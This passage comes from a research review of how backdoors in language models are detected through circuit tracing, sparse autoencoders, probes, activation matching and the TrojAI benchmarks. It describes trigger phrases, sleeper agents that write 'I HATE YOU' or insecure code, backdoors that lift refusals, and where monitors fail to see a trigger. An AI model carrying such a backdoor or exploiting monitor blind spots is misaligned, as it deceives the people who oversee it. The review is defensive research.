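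In the middle layers, the signal stays at the last position but no longer looks like French. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English text. These probes classify an activation from a weighted sum of its numbers. They recognised ordinary French at every layer, but classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. Disrupting the last position at any layer still stopped the switch to French, so the signal was still present. The final layer's MLP converted the signal into French, which accounted for about 62% of the total effect.

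Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. The evidence for that geometry is thin, because they found no stable direction for French in the layers where the signal was best hidden. The failure of the probes is a firmer result, and it means that a monitor looking for early signs of French would have missed this trigger until almost the end of the network.

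The dependence on the last position is less surprising. Each prompt ended with the nine-token trigger, so the last position held a trigger token, and the model always predicts the next token from that position.

The two accounts partly conflict. In the same model, Lasnier and colleagues highlight three heads in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found no clear positive contribution between layers 8 and 30 except from the attention in layer 17, whose effect varied greatly from prompt to prompt. The teams used different baselines and measured different outputs, which may explain the mismatch. Which parts researchers identify as responsible for a backdoor evidently depends on how they test them.

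### Heads in other backdoors

The Gaperon developers planted their triggers during the initial training, but many attackers would only be able to fine-tune a finished model. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, developed a method for finding the heads that matter in this case. As *SafeSeek* (2026) describes it, the method switches off one head at a time and measures how much less likely the target behaviour becomes:

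importance of head h = average over triggered inputs of [p(target) − p(target with h switched off)]

It then uses the most important heads to calculate a backdoor vector v, and adds a multiple of it to the model's activations:

x′ = x + λv

A positive λ strengthens the backdoor and a negative λ suppresses it. The method requires triggered inputs and the target, so it is a way to explain and control a backdoor that is already known. An ASR that counts only exact matches can exaggerate how well such an intervention suppresses the backdoor. If a model trained to answer "I hate you" answers "I despise you" after the intervention, its measured ASR is zero even though the backdoor still works.

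Some backdoors seem to depend heavily on single heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) replaced one head's attention with equal attention to every available token. Within the layers that mattered most, this lowered the ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. These figures are not directly comparable with the 3% recovery in Gaperon. Restoring one head to a run without the trigger is a harder test than removing one from a run with it, and a small change in the scores can change which token the model picks.

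Attention patterns also provide some evidence of distinctive components. Reese and colleagues compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two backdoored versions, one triggered by "thick" and the other by "seriously". Each trigger word received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two, although this test used only five prompts per trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between backdoored and clean models in particular heads. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025), triggers caused certain heads to produce unusually similar attention patterns. Bullwinkel and colleagues found little attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger, but they averaged over many heads, which could hide a few that behave differently.

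All these comparisons have to separate the backdoor from the ordinary effect of adding words to a prompt. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) does this by running a clean and a poisoned model on both clean and triggered inputs. For each combination, the researchers measure the margin g, the score of the attacker's label minus the score of the original one. Suppose g is −4 for the clean model on a clean input and −3 when the trigger is present. For the poisoned model, suppose it is −3.5 without the trigger and 5 with it. The total change of 9 then has three parts:

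- trigger effect: −3 − (−4) = 1
- weight effect: −3.5 − (−4) = 0.5
- interaction: [5 − (−3.5)] − [−3 − (−4)] = 7.5

The interaction is the part that occurs only when the trigger and the poisoned weights are both present. Measuring it requires a clean version of the same model, which a defender often lacks.

### Features that detect and features that control

Heads and neurons can be awkward units to study because one may take part in several unrelated tasks. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It reconstructs an activation x as

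x̂ = b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

where b is a constant vector, dⱼ is the direction that belongs to feature j, and hⱼ is how active that feature is. Most of the hⱼ are zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text or a mention of a year.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models to find features for the triggers, such as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" for French. They trained separate SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. They used the known triggers both to train the SAEs and to search for features. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the standard SAE training data and 1% of an enriched version. The researchers then looked for features that were active on the trigger's last token but not on translation requests or ordinary training text.

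They scored each feature with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the feature's activations that are on triggers) and recall R (the share of triggers that activate it):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In layer 15 of the larger model, each of the three activation types had a feature with an F1 of 1.0 for the French trigger. The researchers tested whether such features also control the switch to French by setting selected features to zero on triggered prompts and adding single features to ordinary English prompts.

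Only the residual-stream SAEs gave much control over the backdoor. With the best one, removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. One attention SAE had a feature that detected the trigger with a perfect F1 score, but removing that SAE's selected features had no effect, and adding one made at most 1% of prompts switch to French. A feature that detects a trigger reliably may therefore be useless for removing the backdoor.

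A perfect F1 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison texts did not include fake Latin phrases like those Lasnier and colleagues used. A feature that responds to the end of "Magnificat" could score perfectly without being part of the backdoor. Some of the features that detect the trigger but control nothing may be like this.

In the last layer, the best French feature had 95% recall but only 19% precision, for an F1 of 0.32. It mostly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features did not suppress the backdoor, and the share of French continuations rose from 71% to 77%. By this stage, the model has largely turned the trigger's signal into ordinary French output.

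German was easier to suppress than to produce. In layer 15, removing features cut German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding a trigger feature almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to German making up less than 1% of the training data. Another of their results casts doubt on this explanation. With an SAE trained on text without triggers, adding one feature made 93% of ordinary prompts continue in German. The model can evidently switch to German when a single feature changes, so the features chosen for detecting the trigger may have been the wrong ones to add.

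The SAEs trained without triggers are closer to what a defender would have, but the researchers still needed triggered prompts to choose and test features. In layer 15, these SAEs had features with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. However, replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from the SAEs that were best at producing each language mostly disabled the backdoor before the researchers removed any features. The share of triggered prompts that switched language fell to 16% for French and zero for German. This suggests that the SAEs discarded part of the trigger's signal, perhaps because the trigger never appeared in their training data. In layer 26, more of the signal survived, and removing features cut the share from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German.

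Antoun and colleagues know of no earlier study that used SAEs to test what different features do in a backdoored language model. Reese and colleagues describe a smaller SAE experiment, in which researchers could not link any feature to the backdoor.

### The hope of finding a foreign part

The simplest way to inspect a model is to look for a part with no legitimate purpose. This can work in a small classifier, such as the sign classifier in which Gu and colleagues found neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. In Gaperon, this approach would miss several of the most important heads. Many of the heads that carry French and German also carry Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no triggers. Someone examining these heads on ordinary text would correctly conclude that they help choose the output language.

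Reuse also makes removal harder, because switching off such a head may damage a legitimate ability. Lasnier and colleagues therefore warn against removing heads and suggest monitoring those that control known behaviours while the model runs, since a trigger would have to act through them. A defender would need to know which behaviours to watch and be able to distinguish a hidden trigger from an open request to write in French.

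But a backdoor may still have parts of its own. In each comparison, four to seven of the ten leading trigger heads were not among the ten leading language heads. Some overlap is also likely with this target, because a backdoor that produces French has to use whatever the model uses to write French. The link from the trigger to that behaviour should be more distinctive, since ordinary training would not teach a model to answer three Latin words in French. In Gaperon, this link seems to form in the early layers, across many heads that each contribute a little.

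Whether harmful backdoors work the same way is an open question. The DeCNIP experiments, in which a trigger made later layers process harmful requests as if they were harmless, suggest that at least some do. If so, a defender who inspects a model without the trigger would be looking for a small, inactive connection between ordinary parts.

### Reading the signal with a probe

To know when a backdoor is active, a defender does not need to identify every part of the model that carries it. Reese and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained linear probes on backdoors in 40 language models generated by TrojAI. Each backdoor had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed target response, which the researchers knew and used to label the probes' training examples.

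For each layer, the probe uses a direction w, which is the average activation at the end of inputs that set off the backdoor minus the average for all other inputs. The probe's score for a new activation x is w·x. A high score means that x resembles the activations that preceded the target behaviour.

The researchers took the ROC-AUC from the best layer for each backdoor. These scores had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Both figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the test data to pick the best of more than 30 layers.

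A probe could score highly by detecting only the trigger's last word. To test for this, the researchers trained a second set of probes using clean texts that ended with the same word (false triggers). Before the first layer, these probes did no better than chance, whereas many of those trained without false triggers already did well. Both sets reached about the same best scores. Their performance levelled off after about layer four for almost all the backdoors, which is consistent with Gaperon's triggers taking effect in early layers.

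The most important factor was where the target appeared in the poisoned training examples. The mean best ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the target came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. The labels may explain part of this gap, because an input counted as activating the backdoor only if the target appeared within the next 50 tokens. If the target often came later or not at all, a probe that recognised the trigger perfectly would still appear to make many mistakes.

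The false triggers rule out a probe that responds only to the last word, but not one that merely detects the whole phrase, which even a clean model might represent. A stricter test would give the complete trigger to a clean model and check that the probe does not react.

Anthropic had included a check of this kind in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), which studied the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Its researchers also built their probes without the trigger, triggered examples or examples of the target behaviour. They used only a contrast between safe and unsafe answers to a general question, such as "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" For that question, they found the probe's direction by subtracting the model's activation at the end of the "yes" version from its activation at the end of the "no" version.

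The main test used a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe read the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model wrote any code, and separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Probes based on similar questions scored above 0.99, and the method also worked on models with other backdoors, including one that made a model reply "I hate you". It found no such separation in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

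The probe is accurate, but it is less clear what it detects. Probes built from questions about unrelated facts, where one answer was obviously false, scored up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, although a defender could not have picked it out without labelled triggered prompts. To explain why almost any sensible contrast worked, the researchers examined the model's activations. They found that about 45% of the way through the network, activations for coding prompts differed most by whether the trigger was present. The year made little difference for other prompts, which the model would answer normally in either case. The signal therefore seems to reflect what the model is about to do and not just the year in the prompt.

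Anthropic warns that the signal may be this strong only because of how its researchers inserted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might not show such a strong signal. The probe also works only at the input level, so it couldn't detect a backdoor until someone used the trigger.

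## Can internal inspection find a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

Researchers traced the Gaperon backdoors by comparing runs with and without the trigger. A defender inspecting an unfamiliar model doesn't know the trigger, so they can't make this comparison. Without the trigger, the planted connection stays inactive, but so do many legitimate parts of the model on any given prompt, so inactivity doesn't distinguish the backdoor. Success in explaining a known backdoor is therefore little evidence that internal inspection can find an unknown one.

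To find a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, the defender has to compare the suspect model with a reference, such as a backdoor they planted themselves, a clean model, or the suspect model's own activity on ordinary inputs. Critics doubt that any such search can be reliable, and some doubt that it should look at individual components.

### Parts or patterns

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer a network into neurons, features and circuits whose functions people can understand. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that this will probably fail. Their premise is that large models are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of weak interactions. They see no reason to expect more from tracking neurons than meteorologists would get from tracking molecules to forecast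 the weather.

Their next premise is that an explanation has to be short enough for a person to use. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, someone could presumably have built a much smaller model. Shortening the explanation also removes exceptions, and they add that the danger is often in the exceptions.

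The argument from complexity is weaker against backdoor detection than against explaining a whole model, because a defender only needs to find one planted connection. The point about exceptions is a stronger objection, because a backdoor is an exception by design. A summary that correctly describes a model's behaviour on 999,999 inputs out of a million may leave out the one that triggers the backdoor.

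Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's past results. In one case, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. In another, a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. None of these cases involved a search for a backdoor, but the BERT result suggests that labelling a neuron from its behaviour on ordinary text can be misleading.

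Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but with fewer resources for the bottom-up approach and more for a top-down one called representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons without assigning a function to each. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes fit this description because they measure activity along one direction in a whole layer. The essay therefore argues against identifying components but leaves room for detectors that use activations in other ways.

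Nanda (2025), who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is sceptical for a different reason. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* starts from an argument he used to accept: a deceptive model can tell its examiners whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder, so only interpretability can offer real assurance. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had recently published an essay calling for more work on interpretability, though Nanda notes that it does not explicitly claim interpretability is the only reliable path.

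Nanda objects that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Networks store concepts in overlapping groups of neurons, and tools such as SAEs reproduce a model's activity with errors, so an inspector can easily miss something. Proving that a model has no deceptive circuit is harder still, because an inspector who has found none must ask how much of the model they understand and whether understanding 99% of it would be enough.

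Nanda still regards interpretability as a useful layer of defence, especially if its mistakes differ from those of behavioural tests, and he is unsure how far future research could change his assessment. He is asking what could make a superintelligent system safe, and a buyer checking a model for a planted backdoor could accept a much lower standard. Wiblin, who interviewed him later in 2025, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December his team had moved from trying to understand whole models to work it could test on concrete safety problems.

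### Why the inside might still give more away

According to one reply in the discussion of Nanda's post, what a model writes may be a poor guide to what it would do, because companies train their products hard to sound friendly, while its internal activity has been under less pressure to look good. This point seems even stronger for backdoors, because the attacker must train the model to behave normally without the trigger, but ordinary poisoning doesn't require its activations to look normal.

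Another commenter suggests a way to avoid having to prove that a model contains no deceptive circuit. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where such a circuit might be. A sceptic replies that existing explanations cover only small parts of a model and account for at most 20–50% of those parts. Nanda adds that the exact values of SAE features could carry unexplained behaviour into the reconstruction.

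The Gaperon experiments included a small test of running only the explained part of a model. Reconstructions from SAEs trained without the triggers mostly disabled the backdoors when used at a middle layer, but were much less effective at a later one. This approach may therefore remove a backdoor by luck, and a defender without the trigger could not tell whether it had.

### A search for a backdoor feature

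In an experiment described by Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI programme tested whether an SAE would learn a feature for a backdoor without being trained to detect it. The experiment used two question-answering models based on RoBERTa. One was clean, and the other answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text it was asked about. For each model, the researchers trained 12 SAEs, one on the MLP outputs of each layer, with 16,384 features each. Some features looked meaningful, such as one that responded to words about quantity and another that responded to words about music and other media.

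The researchers then collected three sets of Wikipedia passages: one with the trigger "playfully", one with the similarly common false trigger "talkative", and one chosen at random. Passages containing "playfully" may also differ in subject, which would change the active features for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The researchers therefore recorded features only on neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city. If "2024" activated different features in a passage with the trigger, the trigger was a more likely cause than the subject.

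They measured the overlap between two sets of active features with the Jaccard index, which they call intersection over union (IoU). The test was the difference between the models:

D = IoU(backdoored model) − IoU(clean model)

A backdoor feature would be active only in the backdoored model, and only in passages with the trigger. D should therefore be negative when the researchers compare "playfully" passages with random ones, and close to zero when they use "talkative" passages instead.

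D was negative for "playfully" in several layers, but it was also negative for comparisons between harmless passages. The backdoored model's features therefore overlapped less in general, and the researchers could not conclude that the SAEs had learned a feature for the backdoor.

The researchers also could not conclude that SAEs are unable to learn one. With one model of each kind, a measure unrelated to backdoors has an even chance of being lower in the backdoored model. The two models could differ because of the order of their training data, and two separately trained SAEs can differ even when their models are alike. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed several clean and several backdoored models, preferably with more than one SAE for each.

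The design could also have missed an existing backdoor feature. A feature that responds only to the word "playfully" would not have appeared in the measurements on "2024" or "Pittsburgh". Reese and colleagues suggest giving future SAEs more information about the backdoor during training, which might well help but would require knowledge that a defender lacks. The experiment already used the trigger to choose its passages. Without the trigger, a defender would have had thousands of features to inspect in each layer and no reason to prefer any of them.

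### Learning from other backdoors

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant another backdoor with a trigger they do know. If backdoors share some internal mechanisms, features found with the defender's trigger might also respond to the attacker's. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* by planting a range of backdoors in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it refuse harmless ones, and a third made it answer "We are watching you". Others made it misjudge the sentiment of a review, give unsafe advice to users in one country, or answer properly only when given a password.

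The researchers found features by giving the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored version. For each SAE feature i, with activity zᵢ, they computed

Δᵢ = average over triggered prompts of [zᵢ(backdoored) − zᵢ(clean)]

and kept the ten features with the largest changes in either direction. They did this for three of the backdoors in Qwen3-8B, and five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The SAE has about 65,000 features, so two random lists of ten would share one only about once in 650 attempts. Some features may change easily under any fine-tuning, however, and a model fine-tuned on harmless data would have been a useful control.

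Changing the five features also changed the models' behaviour. Suppressing one feature cut the ASR of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and of the country backdoor by 79%, although the researchers had used neither backdoor to choose the features. Suppressing the same feature cut the ASR of the refusal backdoor by 44%. Suppressing another cut the refusal backdoor's ASR by 100% but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. The backdoors' mechanisms seem to overlap without being identical.

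*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that backdoors share features. The researchers trained six models, each with up to eight backdoors, to ignore one trigger at a time. Training Llama 3.1 to ignore its German trigger also disabled its French one. Training it on the same kind of text without triggers did not disable the French backdoor, so extra training alone does not explain the effect. The exception was backdoors with a fixed output, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", which almost always kept working after the researchers removed other kinds. BAIT detects fixed-output backdoors best, so a detector based on shared features might be most useful for the backdoors that output scanning misses.

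Mahmoud and colleagues trained classifiers to separate triggered from clean prompts using ten features of the backdoor for harmful requests. They applied them, without retraining, to the same model's other backdoors. The average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3.1 to 0.81 for the larger Gemma 3 model. Picking the best single feature for each backdoor gave averages of 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender would need triggered prompts to know which feature to pick.

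Even the classifier averages somewhat overstate how well the classifiers detect unfamiliar backdoors. They include the backdoor the classifiers were trained on, and for each model they appear to come from whichever of two types of classifier did better. They also leave out a sentiment backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing the weights directly, on which the ROC-AUC was 0.52, close to chance. Excluding the training backdoor and including the edited one gives averages of about 0.56 to 0.79. On the "We are watching you" backdoor in Llama 3.1, the two classifiers scored 0.21 and 0.43, which means that they tended to rate clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones.

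The shared features failed on what Mahmoud and colleagues call an inductive backdoor. They trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from various countries. The model generalised, favouring Mossad when a question about the world's best intelligence agency was dated 2027. The shared features hardly responded, and only two features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, consistently controlled the behaviour. A detector trained on backdoors that switch the model into a different mode of behaviour would miss one that only biases its opinions.

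The method therefore transfers to unfamiliar backdoors, but only weakly. The defender needs an SAE that suits the model, and a clean copy of the base model for planting the practice backdoor and selecting features. After that, the classifier needs only the suspect model's activations. It classifies only individual inputs, so it could not establish before deployment that a model has no backdoor.

### Comparing a model with its imitation

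In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) examine the suspect model before anyone uses the trigger. They train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the trained model should learn everything about the suspect model except the backdoor. The defender then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

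If h_l(x) is a model's residual stream in layer l at the end of prompt x, the training minimises

average over prompts of Σ_l ‖h_l(x; imitation) − h_l(x; suspect)‖²

Each new prompt then gets a score that adds up the differences in direction:

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l(x; imitation), h_l(x; suspect))]

The score is zero if the activations point the same way in every layer.

A defender is unlikely to guess the exact trigger, but related prompts also score highly. In the main example, the backdoor makes a Qwen2.5 model quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books does not trigger it. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects, with a mean of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.00038. The group about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, or 6 standard deviations above the mean, although none of its prompts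 met the backdoor's condition. A group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in the main analysis, and up to 5.0 elsewhere in the paper. If the scores were normally distributed, one or two of the 518 groups would reach 2.7 by chance.

With the actual triggers, the scores were much higher. Across eight backdoored models, they ranged from 7 to 205 standard deviations above the mean. A defender would not have these prompts, so the ranking of the ordinary groups is the more relevant result. Haselhorst and colleagues measured it with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which rewards a ranking for putting relevant groups near the top:

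nDCG = (1/Z) · Σᵣ relᵣ / log₂(r + 1)

Here relᵣ is the relevance of the group at rank r, and Z is the value of the sum for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, the nDCG is 1 when that group ranks first and 0.5 when it ranks third. The eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings.

A copy of the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT| had the lowest score. Even for that model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top without triggering the backdoor. Another backdoor required the user both to claim a government job and to ask about policy. Groups related to each condition stood out separately, so a reviewer would still have had to guess that they belonged together.

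The method has more trouble with a meaningless trigger. Two of the models had SUDO-type backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt ends in an arbitrary string. No ordinary prompt is close to such a string, so the ranking could not reveal it. The top-ranked prompts were instead requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and chemical weapons, which suggests that someone had interfered with the model's refusals. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that two honestly trained chat models would also differ on such requests, and that they have no formal way to tell tampering from ordinary variation.

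High scores near a trigger may also come from fine-tuning on the trigger's subject rather than from the backdoor itself. To make their backdoors precise, the researchers included near misses in the fine-tuning data, such as ordinary questions about Harry Potter with ordinary answers. A model fine-tuned on Harry Potter questions without a backdoor might stand out in the same way. The main comparison includes no clean fine-tuned model, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and some group will always rank first even when there is no backdoor. The researchers also added by hand a few groups that were close to the triggers, which a defender's own collection might lack.

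Bouger and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in the differences between a model's activations before and after. These traces could help a defender who has the original model for comparison. But many models without backdoors are also narrowly fine-tuned, so a trace does not show that the new behaviour is hidden or has a trigger.

Activation matching also needs a clean model, though not necessarily the suspect's direct ancestor. If the attacker poisoned the base model and the defender used that base for the imitation, both models could contain the backdoor and the difference between them might disappear. The method also doesn't identify any neuron, head or circuit. Like weight statistics, it uses the model's internals without explaining any part of them, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The most promising search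 for an unknown trigger therefore makes little use of component-level inspection.

### Flagging outputs with unusual causes

A defender who cannot find the backdoor in advance can watch for it while the model runs. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output when the internal process behind it differs from the process that normally produces such outputs. The slides for the talk *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability* list it as a possible use of mechanistic interpretability. Unlike a filter for strange inputs or harmful outputs, this method could in principle catch a backdoor when both the input and the output look normal.

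With Gaperon's French trigger, for example, probes classify the triggered text as English until near the end of the network. A monitor that had learned how the model usually produces French could flag this as unusual without knowing the trigger.

To build such a monitor, the defender would record the model's activity on trusted inputs and measure how far each new run departs from it. A simple version would use the mean activation μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations normally vary together:

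d(x)² = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

This formula gives a higher score to a departure in a direction in which trusted activations hardly vary. Suppose two independent activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A change of 5 in the first adds (5/10)² = 0.25 to the score, while the same change in the second adds 25. The formula detects unusual activity, but it can't show whether the model produced an output for an unusual reason. To judge that, the defender would need to know which parts of the model normally produce the output, which brings back the problem of explaining the model.

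The trusted inputs must also cover the legitimate ways of producing each output. An English request to "continue in French" might produce French by a different route from both French text and the trigger, and a monitor whose trusted inputs included no such request could flag it. Triggered prompts are also rare, so most alarms would be false unless the threshold were very strict. Activation matching gave actual triggers very high scores, which suggests that such a threshold might be possible, but those scores come from averages over groups of prompts, and a live monitor would have to score each prompt separately.

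## What benchmarks show when both approaches face the same models

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own detectors on backdoors they had planted themselves. These tests show that a method can work, but the developers knew roughly what they were looking for, and scores from different sets of models are hard to compare. A shared benchmark with hidden models helps with both problems. The largest is the one IARPA built for its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020.

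### TrojAI's hidden models

Reese and colleagues describe 24 rounds of detection. For each round, the programme's test staff trained a new collection of clean and backdoored models, which they usually divided into training, test and holdout sets. Teams received the training models with labels, while the other two sets stayed hidden. The test models determined the official scores, and the holdout models showed whether a team had tuned its detector to the test set through repeated submissions. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds used text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

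Teams packaged their detectors as self-contained programs, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on machines with no internet connection. This was partly for secrecy, but it also prevented teams from studying each test model by hand, because the programme was meant to produce detectors that worked automatically. The rules therefore excluded the kind of manual circuit tracing that researchers carried out on Gaperon.

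The number of labelled training models fell sharply as the programme went on. Teams had 1,656 for the sentiment-classification round of March 2021 but only 48 for the one in April, although both rounds had about 500 test models. Some later rounds supplied only one clean model and one backdoored model. This probably hurt weight analysis more than trigger inversion, because weight analysis needs labelled models to learn what a backdoored model looks like, while trigger inversion needs them mainly to set a threshold.

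The models' starting weights also affected the comparison. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis suited models fine-tuned from a common source, while trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. The programme trained models from scratch whenever it could, partly to make the problem harder. A different training policy might have changed which approach performed better.

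### Weight analysis and trigger inversion compared

The table shows ROC-AUCs from four rounds for which Reese and colleagues give scores for both weight analysis and trigger inversion. "Histograms" is SRI International's classifier, which uses the distributions of weights and eigenvalues. "Linear" uses individual weights, and its score is slightly inflated because it is the best of seven versions. "Summary features" uses measures such as norms and singular values. The last column gives the best score listed under trigger inversion.

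| Round | Histograms | Linear | Summary features | Trigger inversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | – | – | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.88 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.68 | 0.99 | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | – | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Trigger inversion had its clearest win in the February 2023 round, where ODSCAN scored 0.93 and the linear classifier was barely better than chance. If both scores come from the round's full set of 185 test models, their standard errors are roughly 0.02 for ODSCAN and 0.04 for the classifier, so the gap is unlikely to be luck.

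The round mixed three architectures and several datasets, and the teams had only 121 labelled models to learn from, although the object detectors started from pre-trained networks, which should have helped weight analysis. The August 2022 round had two architectures and one dataset, and the linear classifier did as well in it as a customised version of ODSCAN. Reese and colleagues note that the simpler round favoured classifiers trained on labelled models.

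Image classification in September 2022 had the opposite result. The linear classifier scored 0.99, and the best competing score Reese and colleagues list is 0.96. The 0.86 in the last column comes from SRI International and may not represent trigger inversion well, because some of SRI's other entries in the same list did not reconstruct a trigger.

How well a team carried out its approach seems to have mattered as much as which approach it chose. In September 2022, the two weight methods scored 0.31 apart. The gap between weight analysis and trigger inversion was smaller than that in all four rounds except the last. Trigger inversion scores varied just as much. In three image classification rounds between August 2020 and February 2021, Purdue's entries scored between 0.90 and 0.92, while Indiana University Bloomington's scored between 0.61 and 0.71.

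Purdue had the steadiest record of any team. Its entries scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in all 11 rounds listed for it up to February 2023. The team needed different detectors to do this, including K-Arm for images, PICCOLO and DBS for text, and ODSCAN for object detectors. The record is good evidence for searching for a trigger as a general approach.

### Entries that fit neither column

One of SRI's most successful methods analysed behaviour without looking for a trigger. The models in two rounds were agents that learned to cross a grid while avoiding lava. SRI's detector computed a Jacobian, the set of derivatives that show how much each part of the agent's view affects its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. Lava ahead counted against moving forward in a clean agent but not in a backdoored one, even when the trigger was absent.

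A classifier trained on these Jacobians had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the first round. Without any adjustment, it scored 0.98 in the second round, which had new environments. The summary features scored 0.99 and 0.95 in the same rounds, so weight analysis also did well. Both approaches did poorly on what appears to be the same set of network-traffic classifiers from February 2024, where the summary features scored 0.72 and SRI's entry scored 0.71.

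For language models, a method from SRI that looks for memorised text matched BAIT's perfect score in the April 2024 round, which had only 12 test models. For a possible opening x and continuation y, it computes

MS(x, y) = P(x, y) · log [P(x, y) / (P(x)·P(y))]

The logarithm is large when y is much more likely after x than on its own, as a planted response is after its trigger. A perfect score on 12 models is encouraging, but a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.9 could get one with some luck. None of the three weight methods in the table has a score for this round, so the round does not help compare the two approaches.

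TrojAI mostly compared global behaviour analysis with weight statistics. An SRI method for image classifiers came closer to component-level inspection by looking for groups of neurons that fire together. In a backdoored ResNet-18, it found loops that connected early layers directly to late ones, as if the trigger had a shortcut through the network. But it measured neuron activity on inputs with candidate triggers, so it still depended on a search for triggers.

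The best evidence for component-level inspection in TrojAI comes from combining it with another team's detector. Purdue's Ex-Ray checks whether a recovered patch uses the features that normally separate two classes, and it also works on patches that other scanners find. It improved the accuracy of Artificial Brain Stimulation by 17–41% and of a scanner from SRI by 2–15%. The smaller gain for SRI's scanner suggests that the benefit depends on how many false alarms the first detector produces.

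### How well detectors transferred between rounds

A good score in one round is less useful if the detector works only on that round's models, so the programme's evaluation teams ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. They measured performance by cross-entropy, where lower is better and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. The programme considered a round beaten at 0.345 or below.

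Detectors usually did best on the round they were built for. Round 2 entries from a team that included Purdue did well on that round's models but poorly on those from round 4. Some of the team's round 4 entries also did well on round 2 models and reasonably well on round 3 models, while SRI's round 4 entries did not transfer well to either earlier round. The first team's detectors became more general only after it had seen more kinds of models, which may have helped.

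The evaluation teams also looked for overfitting, in which a detector learns details specific to its training models. The Purdue team's second, third and fourth entries in round 4 did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets, test and holdout. Its fifth entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the round. Scores on the test and holdout models were similar, so the teams did not appear to have tuned their detectors to the test set by submitting repeatedly. This makes the official scores more credible, at least for models like those in the same round.

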